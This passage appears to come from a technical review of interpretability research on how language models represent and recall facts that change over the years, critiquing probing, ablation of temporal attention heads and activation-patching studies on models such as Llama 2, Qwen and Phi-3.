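
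Comparing these two groups directly would be misleading, because a changeable fact has several right answers over the years, whereas most of these unchanging ones have only one. Fierro and colleagues therefore added ten unchanging relations that have several answers at once, such as the countries that border a given country. They checked that these relations had about as many answers on average as the changeable ones. For example, a country in the dataset has an average of 6.4 neighbours, and an athlete has 7.2 teams. A model may process "Spain borders Portugal" and "Spain borders France" much like two sentences that put Ronaldo at two clubs.

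The experiment covered the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon, and an instruction-tuned version of each. Each model was given a complete statement that included the answer but no year. A linear probe then used the last layer's hidden state at the last token to classify the fact as changeable or unchanging. None of the test relations appeared in the probe's training data. Accuracy was 74 to 88% when the unchanging facts had several answers, and mostly 85 to 89% when they had one. A classifier that used only the words in the question templates reached 60% and 64% respectively.

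To check that the probe wasn't simply memorising, Fierro and colleagues used a control task, a method John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each relation a random label and retrained the probe. The labels have no meaning, but a probe that can recognise the relation "head coach" can still learn its label.

Fierro and colleagues measured how many bits it would take to send someone all the labels in batches, if both sides retrained the probe after every batch and used it to predict the next one. The easier the labels are to learn, the fewer bits this takes. They couldn't use accuracy on new relations, because random labels for one set of relations don't help a probe predict those for another. With no probe, the 6,820 labels in the comparison with multiple-answer facts would take 6,820 bits. With LLaMA's hidden states, the real labels took 1,058 bits and the random ones 3,354.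 The real labels took fewer bits than the random ones in all six models.

The control makes it unlikely that the probe succeeds only by memorising a label for each relation, but the probe could still be using some other difference between the two groups. Seven of the 13 changeable relations have a person as the answer, such as a head coach or a chairperson, and none of the ten unchanging relations with several answers do. Labelling a fact changeable whenever its answer is a person would score about 69% on the test relations in that comparison. The probes scored higher in every model, in some cases only slightly, so they probably detect more than the type of answer.

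Fierro and colleagues also compared the models' confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token, and how easily the models accepted a new answer. To test acceptance, they took facts that a model knew well, put "Imagine that" and an invented alternative in the prompt, and asked the question again.

| Model | Confidence: one answer / several / changeable | Accepted the new answer: one answer / several / changeable |
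|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.27 | 71.8% / 65.0% / 58.8% |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA) | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.54 | 73.4% / 86.2% / 84.5% |
| Llama 2 | 0.55 / 0.41 / 0.28 | 56.6% / 65.4% / 72.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.88 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 39.7% / 39.3% / 52.6% |
| Falcon | 0.37 / 0.26 / 0.19 | 44.9% / 38.2% / 61.0% |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.48 / 0.39 / 0.28 | 30.2% / 33.1% / 52.8% |

All six models were least confident and least accurate on changeable facts, so the lower confidence may partly reflect poorer knowledge. Changeable facts were the easiest to update in four models, but LLaMA showed the opposite pattern. The samples were as small as 136 facts, for Falcon. The update test put the new answer in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

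A model could represent "head coach" as a job that changes hands without representing who held it in 2014. Changeability could also be detectable in the hidden state whether the model stores separate entries for each year, a career timeline or a list of candidates.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can predict a property that the language model doesn't use. Training a probe means searching the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state for the weighted sum that best predicts the property, and later layers may never compute anything like that sum. The property may also be a by-product of something else, as when the vocabulary around a name indicates its era. A control task doesn't solve this problem, since it tests only what the probe can learn.

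Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, ran into both problems. They trained probes on six models to detect whether a fact, such as who coaches a club, had changed since the model's training data ended. The first probes had an AUROC of at least 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But the changed facts came mostly from questions about years after the end of the training data, so a probe could do well by detecting the year in the question. When the researchers used only questions about those later years, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. The best layer also changed in five of the six models, moving from layer 10 to layer 33 in Gemma 2 9B, so without this control they would have looked for the signal in the wrong part of the model.

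Even the controlled signal had little effect on the models' ordinary answers. It changed the scores of competing answers only when Elbadry and colleagues amplified it beyond its normal strength.

Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small test of whether a model uses such information. They took one neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates and fixed it at different values while the model completed a statement that a song, film or book "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three. This is evidence that the model uses date information when the date is itself the answer. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied a year that acts as a condition on the answer in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They found a one-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls whether the next verb is past or future, but this concerns grammar rather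 than stored facts.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Dissecting Recall* found that facts are located partly in what attention heads extract, and a head can extract information that a linear probe misses. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), a model recalls two relations equally well, but a linear probe can read the answers to only one of them from the subject's hidden state.

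### A year probe for new subjects

Two other probe designs would test more directly whether a fact and its year are separable. Apparently nobody has published either in exactly this form, though such a paper would be easy to miss.

The first experiment would use prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and read the hidden state at the last token of the name. Researchers would train a probe to predict the year from prompts about footballers and their clubs, then test it on prime ministers and their offices. The probe should succeed if the model keeps a separate time variable at that token, and fail if each subject–year pair has its own code. Under the candidate hypothesis, the probe could succeed or fail, depending on whether the year reaches the subject's tokens before the model selects a candidate answer. If the probe works on new footballers but not on prime ministers, that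 would suggest an intermediate scheme, such as a separate time code for each relation.

Success would be less conclusive than it sounds. For a probe with weights $w$, the decomposition of the hidden state into a subject part, a shared year component and a pair-specific part gives

$$w \cdot h(s,t) = w \cdot e_s + w \cdot y_t + w \cdot i_{(s,t)}$$

The probe transfers if there is a direction $w$ in which the shared component $y_t$ varies with the year and the other two terms stay small. Even then, the pair-specific part could be large in every other direction and alone determine which club the model selects.

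As a control, researchers could test the probe on prompts that contain the same years but ask about facts that don't change. If it reads the year equally well there, it may only be detecting a copy of the input. They could also replace the year with an event, such as "When London hosted the Olympics" for 2012, so that the digits never appear. Because TempLAMA covers only 11 years, a probe might learn 11 unrelated codes rather than an ordered scale. Leaving 2015 out of the probe's training data would test for this.

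The closest published experiment is a causal one by Niwa and colleagues, which measures the effect on the answer directly. For each pair of years, they averaged the difference between the two years' hidden states over other subjects. They added that average to a new subject's state at the last token of the name and blocked all the question's later tokens from attending to the year. For comparison, they inserted the subject's true state for the target year. The score is the share of the normal difference between the two answers' logits that each replacement recovered, at the layer where the two replacements differed most:

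| Model | True state for the year | Average shift from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.24 | −0.01 |

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the time-variable hypothesis, in which the model adds the same "2010" vector to every subject's state and later layers use it to find the answer. However, choosing the layer with the widest gap makes the difference look somewhat larger, and averaging over many subjects could obscure a year code that differs between footballers and politicians. The test also covers only the subject's last token, so a shared time variable could still operate at the final token of the prompt. A year probe might also still decode 2010 perfectly from the subject's state.

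### An object probe for another year

The other design would train a probe to name a player's club from the hidden state at the player's name, using 2010 prompts labelled with each player's 2010 club. Researchers would first check that the probe works on 2010 prompts about players it was not trained on, since a probe that had only memorised names would fail there. They would then apply it to hidden states from 2020 prompts about players who had changed clubs since 2010.

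| What the 2010 probe finds in 2020 prompts | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| The 2020 club | The state already reflects the stated year, and each club has the same code in both years. Separate entries could produce this, but so could early selection from a single dated record. |
| The 2010 club | The state is much the same whatever the year, and the probe has learned to read the part about 2010. This fits a career timeline with a separate time variable. |
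| Several of the player's clubs, ranked the same way in both years | The state contains candidates, and the model chooses among them later. |
| No club reliably | Each year's entry may have its own code, which fits separate entries. |

The year has to come before the name, since otherwise the state at the name would be identical in both prompts. Probing every layer would also be worthwhile, because a change from the 2010 club to the 2020 club partway through the model would show roughly where the selection happens.

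Such a probe could well work. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could read answers such as a person's birthplace or occupation from the subject's hidden state in five language models, and that middle and late layers gave much better results than the input vectors. Its prompts did not include a year, though, and a player's club may be harder to read than a birthplace because the hidden state may have to represent several clubs. A linear probe can also fail on a relation that the model recalls perfectly well, as one did in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*.

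## Attention heads that matter for year-dependent facts

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, removed parts of language models and measured how much worse the models performed. This method can show which components a model needs, which a probe can't do because it only reads hidden states. They report that one or two attention heads in each model, which they call *temporal heads*, help it recall year-dependent facts but contribute almost nothing to recalling unchanging ones.

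Their main models were Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. All three came out in 2023 or 2024, and each has 1,024 attention heads.

### Finding a circuit

Park and colleagues treat a model as a network whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Each component connects to every later one through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this network that accounts for a particular answer.

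To find the circuit for a fact with subject $s$ and relation $r$, they score each connection $e$ by how much log-probability the right answer $o_k$ for year $T_k$ loses without it:

$$S(e, T_k) = \log p_G(o_k \mid s, r, T_k) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o_k \mid s, r, T_k)$$

Here $G$ is the full model and $G \setminus e$ is the model without that connection. They keep connections that score above 0.1. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.1 means that removing the connection lowers the probability by about a tenth, for example from 60% to 54%.

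A model of this size has more than a million connections, too many to remove one at a time. EAP-IG, a faster method that Michael Hanna and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the scores from gradients. It compares the original prompt with a "corrupted" one, which for year-dependent facts changes the year to one with a different answer. If the original is about David Beckham's club in 2004 (Real Madrid), the corrupted one might be about his club in 1999 (Manchester United). Connections that help equally with any question about Beckham should then get low scores.

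The year-dependent facts came from Wikidata. Park and colleagues report circuits for two subjects in each of four categories: athletes' teams, presidents, chief executives and national defence budgets. They cover three years for each subject (1999, 2004 and 2009), for a total of 24 circuits per model. They compared these with circuits for four kinds of unchanging fact: the category an object belongs to, the colour inside a fruit, the number of sides of a shape, and the value of a Roman numeral.

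| Model | Temporal heads | Average connections: year-dependent / unchanging | Average reproduction score: year-dependent / unchanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 15, head 0; layer 18, head 3 | 87 / 110 | 54.6 / 67.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Layer 17, head 15 | 40 / 103 | 41.4 / 60.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | Layer 10, head 13 | 39 / 88 | 66.9 / 56.3 |

The last column is the circuit reproduction score, which measures how well a circuit works without the rest of the model. It compares the circuit's performance $P$ with the full model's performance $B$, both measured as a difference between the logits of competing answers. A circuit that does at least as well as the full model scores 100. If both numbers are positive and the circuit does worse, the score is in effect

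$$100 \times e^{-(B-P)/B}$$

Park and colleagues take an average above 50 as a sign that the circuits capture the model's recall well, but this formula is generous. A circuit that keeps half of the full model's performance scores 61, and one that keeps almost none still scores about 37. Llama 2's average of 54.6 for year-dependent facts would correspond to keeping roughly 39% of the performance, and Qwen's 41.4 to roughly 12%. (These conversions treat each average as if it came from a single circuit.)

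The scores also come from larger circuits than the ones in the table. Park and colleagues pruned the network with EAP-IG and scored what was left before applying the threshold of 0.1. This is how Phi-3-mini's defence circuits can score 73 with a single connection each. The small circuits therefore help identify candidate components, but they are far from a complete account of how the model finds the answer.

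### Heads that appear only with years

Most MLP layers in the circuits for year-dependent facts also appeared in the circuits for unchanging facts. The temporal heads appeared in almost every year-dependent circuit but in no circuit for unchanging facts. When Park and colleagues also accepted heads that appeared in only 70 to 80% of the year-dependent circuits, they found more in Llama 2, including head 17 in layer 20, and called these backup temporal heads. No head appeared only in circuits for unchanging facts. Recalling year-dependent facts therefore seems to use much of the same circuitry as recalling unchanging facts, plus a few extra heads.

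In Llama 2, the temporal heads attend strongly to the opening "In 19xx" and to the subject that follows. Park and colleagues suggest that the heads bind the year to the subject. They don't respond to just any number or opening phrase, since they were absent from the circuits for shapes and Roman numerals, and from the circuit for fruit, whose prompts begin with "On the inside".

The comparison still changes two things at once, because the year-dependent prompts contain a year and have an answer that depends on it, while the unchanging prompts described in the paper have neither. A head that attends to any date would pass this test, even if it did the same in "In 2004, the capital of France was", where the year doesn't affect the answer. The subjects also differ, with athletes, countries and companies in the year-dependent prompts and fruit, shapes and everyday objects in the unchanging ones.

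### Do shared MLP layers mean a shared store?

The overlap is some evidence for the time-variable hypothesis. Earlier work attributes much factual recall to MLP layers, so the overlap suggests that a model keeps its facts in one store and handles time separately through attention. But a whole MLP layer is a coarse unit, with about 11,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B. One layer could hold separate entries for Beckham in 1999, Beckham in 2004 and the colour of a kiwi fruit, and it would appear in the circuits for all three. Overlap between year-dependent and unchanging facts is also little evidence of whether two years of the same fact share anything.

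In an appendix, however, Park and colleagues infer that Llama 2 effectively treats the subject in a given year as a unique entity, which is close to the separate-entries hypothesis. They gave the model prompts such as "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team", corrupted the hidden states of certain tokens, and restored the original states in one layer or group of layers at a time. The probability of the right club recovered most when they restored the states for the subject and the year together, especially in layers 10 to 20. Restoring the relation's tokens helped less.

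The experiment doesn't establish this either, since the model could already have selected Messi's club from a single dated record by those layers. The evidence is also limited to example heatmaps for two years, with no average over a large set of facts. It does suggest that the year affects the answer through the subject's tokens, at least when the year comes first.

### Removing the heads

A circuit only suggests which heads matter. To test whether the temporal heads do, Park and colleagues set their output weights to zero. They then measured the probability of the right answer relative to other candidates from the period, such as a country's successive presidents, with the candidates' probabilities adding up to 100%. They also included three categories for which they reported no circuits: each country's highest-grossing film of the year, its GDP and its inflation rate.

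The table gives percentages before and after ablation, except for TriviaQA, a general quiz dataset, where it gives F1 scores. The Llama 2 results are averaged over the ablations of its heads.

| Category | Llama 2 7B | Qwen1.5 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
| Presidents | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
| Chief executives | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
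| Defence budgets | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| Highest-grossing films | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
| **All year-dependent facts** | **29.7 → 25.6** | **22.4 → 19.8** | **35.4 → 26.0** |
| Unchanging facts | 61.8 → 61.7 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 59.8 → 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.4 → 54.9 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

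As expected, all three models lose points on year-dependent facts, by 2.6 to 9.4 on average, and change little elsewhere. The individual categories are less consistent. Phi-3-mini has the largest average loss, but 94% of it comes from defence budgets. Without that category, its average falls only from 29.1 to 28.4. Its original score of 73.7 for defence budgets is also odd, since the other two models scored below 14. Park and colleagues attribute Phi-3-mini's stronger reaction to its small size, but size doesn't explain why no other category fell by more than 2.5 points.

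Removing the head could hardly have lowered accuracy in several of the other categories, where it was already low. A country has 11 annual GDP figures between 1999 and 2009, so if these were the candidates, guessing would be right about 9% of the time. All three models started close to that for GDP and inflation.

The best evidence comes from presidents, chief executives and films in Llama 2 and Qwen. The film result in Llama 2 is the most striking, because films were not among the reported circuits and the score fell by more than half. But the test had only 33 film questions, covering three countries. Scores for athletes' teams, the category closest to the Ronaldo example, barely changed in any model.

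Even for presidents, Llama 2 keeps most of its ability after ablation, still giving the right president an average probability of 75.6%. The backup heads might be compensating, but the reported results don't include a test that also removes them.

### What the ablation leaves open

Park and colleagues report no ablation of randomly chosen heads in the main text or appendix. Their results on unchanging facts and TriviaQA show that the temporal heads aren't important for everything a model does, but not that removing them harms year-dependent facts more than removing others of the 1,024 heads would. Removing any head might harm year-dependent facts more than other facts, because their candidate answers are close in probability. Fierro and colleagues found that models were least confident on changeable facts, so even general damage could affect those facts first. Repeating the ablation with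 a few hundred random heads from the same layers would settle this.

The unchanging facts are also a weaker control than they seem because, if their prompts contain no year, removing a head that reads years can't affect them. On TriviaQA, the F1 score changes only when the model's answer changes. An ablation that lowered the probability of the right answer from 60% to 50% would often leave that score unchanged, while the same drop would be fully measured for a year-dependent fact.

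After ablation, Llama 2 often favoured a president from another year, as the candidate hypothesis predicts. But Park and colleagues' measure compares only candidate answers, so the rescaled figures would look much the same if the ablated model had given most of its probability to something unrelated.

The results for South Korea's presidents also varied by year. Ablating head 3 in layer 18 did more damage for 2004 than for 2002. Across the heads, the probability of wrong answers rose most around changes of president, between 2002 and 2003 and between 2007 and 2008. A weakened or blurred time signal would have this effect, since a small error about the year matters most near a change of president. But almost any damage would have the same effect if the model is already less certain in those years.

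Under all three hypotheses, something must carry the year from its token to where the model uses it, so a temporal head would fit any of them. The ablation is moderate evidence that specific heads carry information about the year, but little evidence about how the model stores the facts. Niwa and colleagues later did compare against matched random heads, and found that heads sensitive to the relation matter more for reading the subject than heads sensitive to time.

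### Dates without digits

If a temporal head represents time, it should also respond when the prompt identifies a year without naming it. Park and colleagues therefore replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" and rebuilt the circuits. In another example, they described 1999 as the year Barcelona hosted the Champions League final.

The same heads appeared, but less strongly, and sometimes scored below the usual threshold of 0.1. The reproduction score for prompts about presidents was 40.3. With ordinary years, Llama 2's circuits for the presidents of Argentina and South Korea had scored 61.0 and 65.6. By the formula above, 40.3 would mean the circuit keeps less than a tenth of the model's performance.

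The weaker response is unsurprising, because the model must first link the Athens Olympics to 2004. The result makes it unlikely that the heads respond only to digits. However, the indirect prompts still contain the words "in the year", which may be enough to activate a head that responds to time expressions. There is no reported ablation with indirect dates, so it is unclear whether the model needs these heads to answer such questions.

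### The editing test

In their last experiment, Park and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by adding to a head's activity. They call this temporal knowledge editing, although it leaves the weights alone and lasts only for one run. They started with prompts that the model answers confidently, such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was". From these they extracted a head's value vector at the year, which is what later tokens receive when they attend to the year through that head. They averaged it over the source prompts and added it at the same position in a prompt that the model gets wrong:

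$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{target}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{source}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{1, 3, 6\}$$

In the main example, the model's answer for Russia's president in 2009 changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer. Park and colleagues repeated the procedure for every head in the model and counted the successes. In Llama 2, head 3 in layer 18 had the most successes, and the backup head 17 in layer 20 was also near the top. The temporal head did best in Qwen too. In Phi-3-mini, adding the vector had little effect with any head, including the temporal one.

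This comparison across all heads is something the ablation lacked, and it makes the result for Llama 2 and Qwen more convincing. It also looks like a test of whether a year signal transfers from one subject to another, which would favour a shared time variable. But since tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the state at the year in a prompt that begins "In 2009" contains nothing about South Korea or Russia. If the source and target prompts both begin with the same words, as in these examples, the two vectors are therefore identical, and the formula reduces to

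$$a_{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda)\, a_{\text{target}}$$

The edit then makes the existing signal two, four or seven times as strong. This suggests that the model had the right answer available but gave the year too little weight, which is similar to what Asai and colleagues' prompting results suggested. The edit doesn't show that information about 2009 learned from South Korea's presidents can identify Russia's president.

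A more informative version would replace the vector in the 2009 prompt with the one from prompts about 2004. If the head's signal determines which year the model uses, the answer should shift to Putin, who was president in 2004. Testing countries that had several presidents over the period would also help, because with only two main candidates, almost any disturbance that moves the answer away from one will favour the other.

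### Newer models

Park and colleagues left many newer models out of their main analysis because their software didn't support grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation to save memory. Llama 3 and many later open models use this design. The researchers still tested Llama 3 8B and found two candidate heads, in layers 18 and 23, but the circuits were less detailed and reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

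In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) adapted the software and repeated the search on three newer models. They found three temporal heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 0, 2 and 7, and found none in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

The Gemma heads are in much earlier layers than those in Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which were in layers 15 to 18. A head in layer 0 works directly on the input vectors, so it can pass on which year the prompt mentions but can't use anything later layers compute about that year. It may have a different role from Llama 2's heads despite the shared name.

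The failures in the other two models don't prove that those models lack such heads. The models are small, and a search for heads that recur across circuits could miss a function spread over many heads. Still, the replication gives little reason to expect a few dedicated heads in every model, and nobody appears to have run the search on a model close to frontier size. Govindan and colleagues also found later MLP components that this kind of circuit search misses.

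*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studied a different task, how models handle dates in documents supplied with the prompt, and it shows how stricter controls can change the interpretation of results. The researchers selected heads in a Qwen and a Llama model using 10 examples and tested them on 10 others. Eight of the ten Qwen heads and seven of the fifteen Llama heads passed. They then tested the same groups of heads on plain date comparisons and on a task unrelated to time, which asked whether a number passed a threshold.

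One late group of Llama heads was about equally involved in all three tasks. The other groups were more involved with time but still active on the controls. The researchers concluded that the heads are part of a general pathway for comparing values and making decisions, with some emphasis on time. The dates were in the documents, so the experiment doesn't test recall from memory. It does show that heads can seem specific to time mainly because the experiment that found them used dates.

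## Tracing how a stated year selects the answer

Removing an attention head that reads the year doesn't show which part of the model receives that information next. Niwa and colleagues traced the information from the year token to the answer, in what appears to be the most direct published test of how a model combines a stated year with a subject.

### Facts and paired prompts

The facts come from the 34,962-item test set of TempLAMA, the collection of dated Wikidata questions. Niwa and colleagues grouped the items by subject and relation. For example, all the questions about Ronaldo's club formed one group. They kept a group only if the correct answer changed over the years and the model gave at least two different correct answers for different years. Within those groups, they used only the questions the model answered correctly.

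Each question is an unfinished sentence such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Five completed examples of the same form come before it in the prompt, and none shares its year, subject or relation. For most experiments, the researchers then copied the prompt and changed only the year in the question, to one with a different answer. They kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. They also dropped pairs whose answers begin with the same token, because they measured the model's preference at the first token of the answer.

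Below, the 2010 prompt (Real Madrid) and the 2020 prompt (Juventus) stand for any such pair.

The researchers tried several open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose the four with the highest scores: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B. The last is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the four models are not four independent replications.

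### Two places where the year enters

The researchers used attention knockout, the method Geva and colleagues introduced for ordinary facts, to find out which tokens' attention to the year affects the answer. They blocked one group of tokens from attending to "2010" over nine neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of "Real Madrid" fell. They then repeated this at successively higher layers.

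Blocking the subject's tokens ("Cristiano Ronaldo") lowered the answer's probability earliest, in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the final token ("for") made little difference in the earliest layers but lowered the probability from the middle of the model onwards. Blocking the rest of the relation ("played") had only a slight effect, in the middle layers. The order was the same in all four models, although the size of the effects varied.

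The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes. In the *subject-mediated route*, information about the year moves to "Ronaldo" and later from there to the final token. In the *direct route*, it moves straight from the year to the final token. The two routes can share layers and heads because each is defined by the path the information takes.

### What the year changes at the subject

If the model adds information about the year to the hidden state at "Ronaldo", that state should differ between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer. To test this with activation patching, the researchers ran the 2020 prompt and, one layer at a time, replaced the state at the last token of the name with the state from the 2010 prompt. They recorded how the logits of three kinds of answer changed.

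In all four models, the logit of the 2010 answer rose and that of the 2020 answer fell. The average logit of the subject's answers for other years changed little. The effect was largest in the middle layers. So the year makes the hidden state for Ronaldo favour one of his clubs, rather than making all of them more likely.

This happens before the model has read what the question is about. "Played for" comes after the name, so the state at "Ronaldo" can't contain it, and the examples at the start of the prompt give no hint because they all use other relations. Whatever the model retrieves for Ronaldo in 2010 must be useful for a question it hasn't seen. This may be easier for a footballer, because the club is the obvious thing that varies by year. Still, any separate entry at this token would have to be for "Ronaldo in 2010" rather than "Ronaldo's club in 2010".

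Niwa and colleagues describe the result as selection among competing answers. The patching shows that the model's preference moves from one answer to the other, but the result would look the same if the 2010 state had retrieved a different entry. There would be better evidence that the model brings up several candidates if Ronaldo's state favoured all his real clubs over clubs he never played for, whatever the year. The average over other years could also hide movements in opposite directions, such as a rise for one club and an equal fall for another.

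### The shared-year-offset control

A simpler possible explanation for the patching result is that the year adds the same "2010" vector to every subject's state, and later layers use that vector to find the answer. This is the simplest form of the time-variable hypothesis. Those layers would have to combine the vector with the subject nonlinearly, as the example of players A and B showed.

Under this explanation, it should be possible to turn a subject's 2020 state into its 2010 state by adding a fixed vector. For subject $i$ at layer $\ell$, with target year $t$ and original year $\bar{t}$:

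$$h_i^{\ell}(t) \approx h_i^{\ell}(\bar{t}) + \tau^{\ell}(t, \bar{t})$$

The offset $\tau$ depends on the two years and the layer but not on the subject. The researchers estimated it by averaging the difference between each subject's two states, using subjects with the same pair of years. They split the subjects into five groups and estimated the offsets for each group from the other four, so Ronaldo's offset used no data about him. They averaged each subject's states first so that subjects with many questions would not dominate.

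They then ran the 2020 prompt, replacing the state at the last token of the name with either the true 2010 state or the 2020 state plus the offset. They blocked the question's later tokens from attending to the year, so information about 2010 could reach the answer only through the replaced state.

They measured the result as a recovery score. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the 2010 answer minus that of the 2020 answer. Then

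$$R = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{2010} - m_{2020}}$$

The denominator is the difference between the two prompts without any intervention. The numerator is the change caused by the replacement, measured against the same blocked run with the ordinary 2020 state. A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the full normal effect of changing the year.

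The true state's scores range from 0.24 to 0.38. Scores well below 1 are expected because the direct route was closed. The offset's scores range from −0.01 to 0.10, or 21% of the true state's effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen, 26% in Ministral and 0% in DeepSeek. The difference between the two was statistically significant in every model.

The decomposition of a hidden state into a subject part $e_s$, a shared year component $y_t$ and a pair-specific part $i_{(s,t)}$ makes it clearer what the experiment compares. Averaging over many subjects should mostly cancel their pair-specific parts and leave the difference between the two shared year components. The two replacements are then roughly

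$$\text{true state: } e_s + y_t + i_{(s,t)} \qquad\qquad \text{offset: } e_s + y_t + i_{(s,\bar{t})}$$

They differ only in the last term. The true state's much larger effect therefore comes from something specific to this subject in this year.

The test may understate the shared component because the scores come from the layer with the widest gap, and the average mixes footballers with politicians, for whom the model may encode 2010 differently. The test would also miss a code that doesn't work by addition, such as one that rescales parts of the state by a different amount for each subject.

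The offset may also fail because the patched state still contains Ronaldo's specific part for 2020, as the last term shows. If an earlier layer has already used the year to select Juventus, adding a general "2010" signal afterwards may be too late to change the answer. One could instead add the offset to the average of Ronaldo's states over all years, which favours no particular year. If the model then answered Real Madrid, a shared year signal would be enough to select the club when the model hadn't already selected one.

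The plain version of the hypothesis still seems wrong, even allowing for these objections. By the middle layers, the part of the subject's state that affects the answer is mostly specific to subject and year.

This doesn't show that the weights contain a separate entry for each year, because an early layer could have picked the club from a single dated record. The average offset would fail in that case too, because averaging over other players would mix their clubs together.

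### A different picture in Llama 3

Huang and colleagues traced Llama 3 8B Instruct, a close relative of one of these models, and came to a partly different conclusion. They used 500 facts that change over time and that the model answered correctly. In each run they added noise to some of the input tokens, restored one component's original output at one token, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

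With noise on the subject, restoring the MLP output at the subject's last token in layer 4 raised the probability by 0.549, the largest effect of any MLP layer. With noise on the date, restoring the early layers' MLP outputs at the same token barely changed the probability. The subject's state also changed little with the date. In layers 4 to 8, the cosine similarity between its states in a prompt with an earlier date and one with a later date was at least 0.97, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the subject without regard to time, and that later layers use the date to choose the answer.

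Much of this is compatible with Niwa and colleagues' results. Layers 4 to 8 are early in a 32-layer model, whereas patching the subject's state had the most effect in the middle layers. The year may reach the subject's token only after most of the general information about the subject is in place. High similarity is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. That difference is large enough to contain a component that decides between two clubs.

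The methods also differ. Restoring one MLP output returns a single layer's contribution, while replacing a whole state brings in everything that has accumulated there, including what attention has copied from the year. Huang and colleagues also don't state that the model had to give different correct answers for two dates. If the model gives the same answer regardless of the date for some of their facts, the date would probably have little effect on the subject's state in those cases.

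The disagreement about the final token is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues found that attention carries information about the date to that token most strongly in layers 10 to 15, before the subject's information arrives at around layer 16. This fits a direct route. But they also edited a copy of the model to hold a new fact alongside each old one, then blocked the final token from attending to the date. Blocking this attention in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts with both answers correct from 74% to 23%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15 left the share at 74%, and blocking it in all later layers left it at 73%. In Niwa and colleagues' experiment, it was instead the early layers that made little difference.

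The edited model may be a special case. The changes edited into it were invented, and the two prompts could use the same year with different wording, such as "Prior to 2027" and "From 2027 onward". A model can tell those apart from the wording alone, and may do so earlier than it can interpret a year. The test also covered only 100 facts in one model. Niwa and colleagues have stronger evidence that the subject's state comes to depend on the year, since both knockout and patching support this in four models. The layers at which the final token depends on the year remain uncertain.

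### Which heads read the subject

Once Ronaldo's state favours Real Madrid, attention heads still have to carry that information to the final token. Niwa and colleagues investigated which heads do this and what controls them. They compared the effect of changing the year with that of changing the relation, for example from "played for" to "was attending", which has the same number of tokens.

They first looked at how the heads in each layer divide up the reading of the subject. Let $\pi_h$ be head $h$'s share of its layer's total attention from the final token to the last token of the name. The change between two prompts is

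$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_h |\pi_h - \pi'_h|$$

$D$ is 0 if every head keeps its share and 1 if completely different heads take over. Changing the relation produced a larger $D$ than changing the year at every layer of all four models. The year affects what is in the subject's state, and the relation affects which heads read it. That makes sense if the year has already changed the subject's state, because the same heads can then read from the same position and retrieve a different club.

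A change in attention needn't affect the answer, so the researchers also removed heads. They scored each head by how much more its attention to the subject changed with the relation than with the year:

$$s = \text{average of } \bigl( |\alpha - \alpha_{\text{relation}}| - |\alpha - \alpha_{\text{year}}| \bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the head's attention from the final token to the subject's last token in the original prompt, and the other two are its attention after each change. The researchers called the top tenth of heads *relation-sensitive*, which is about 100 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the heads using four fifths of the question groups and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth served once as the test set.

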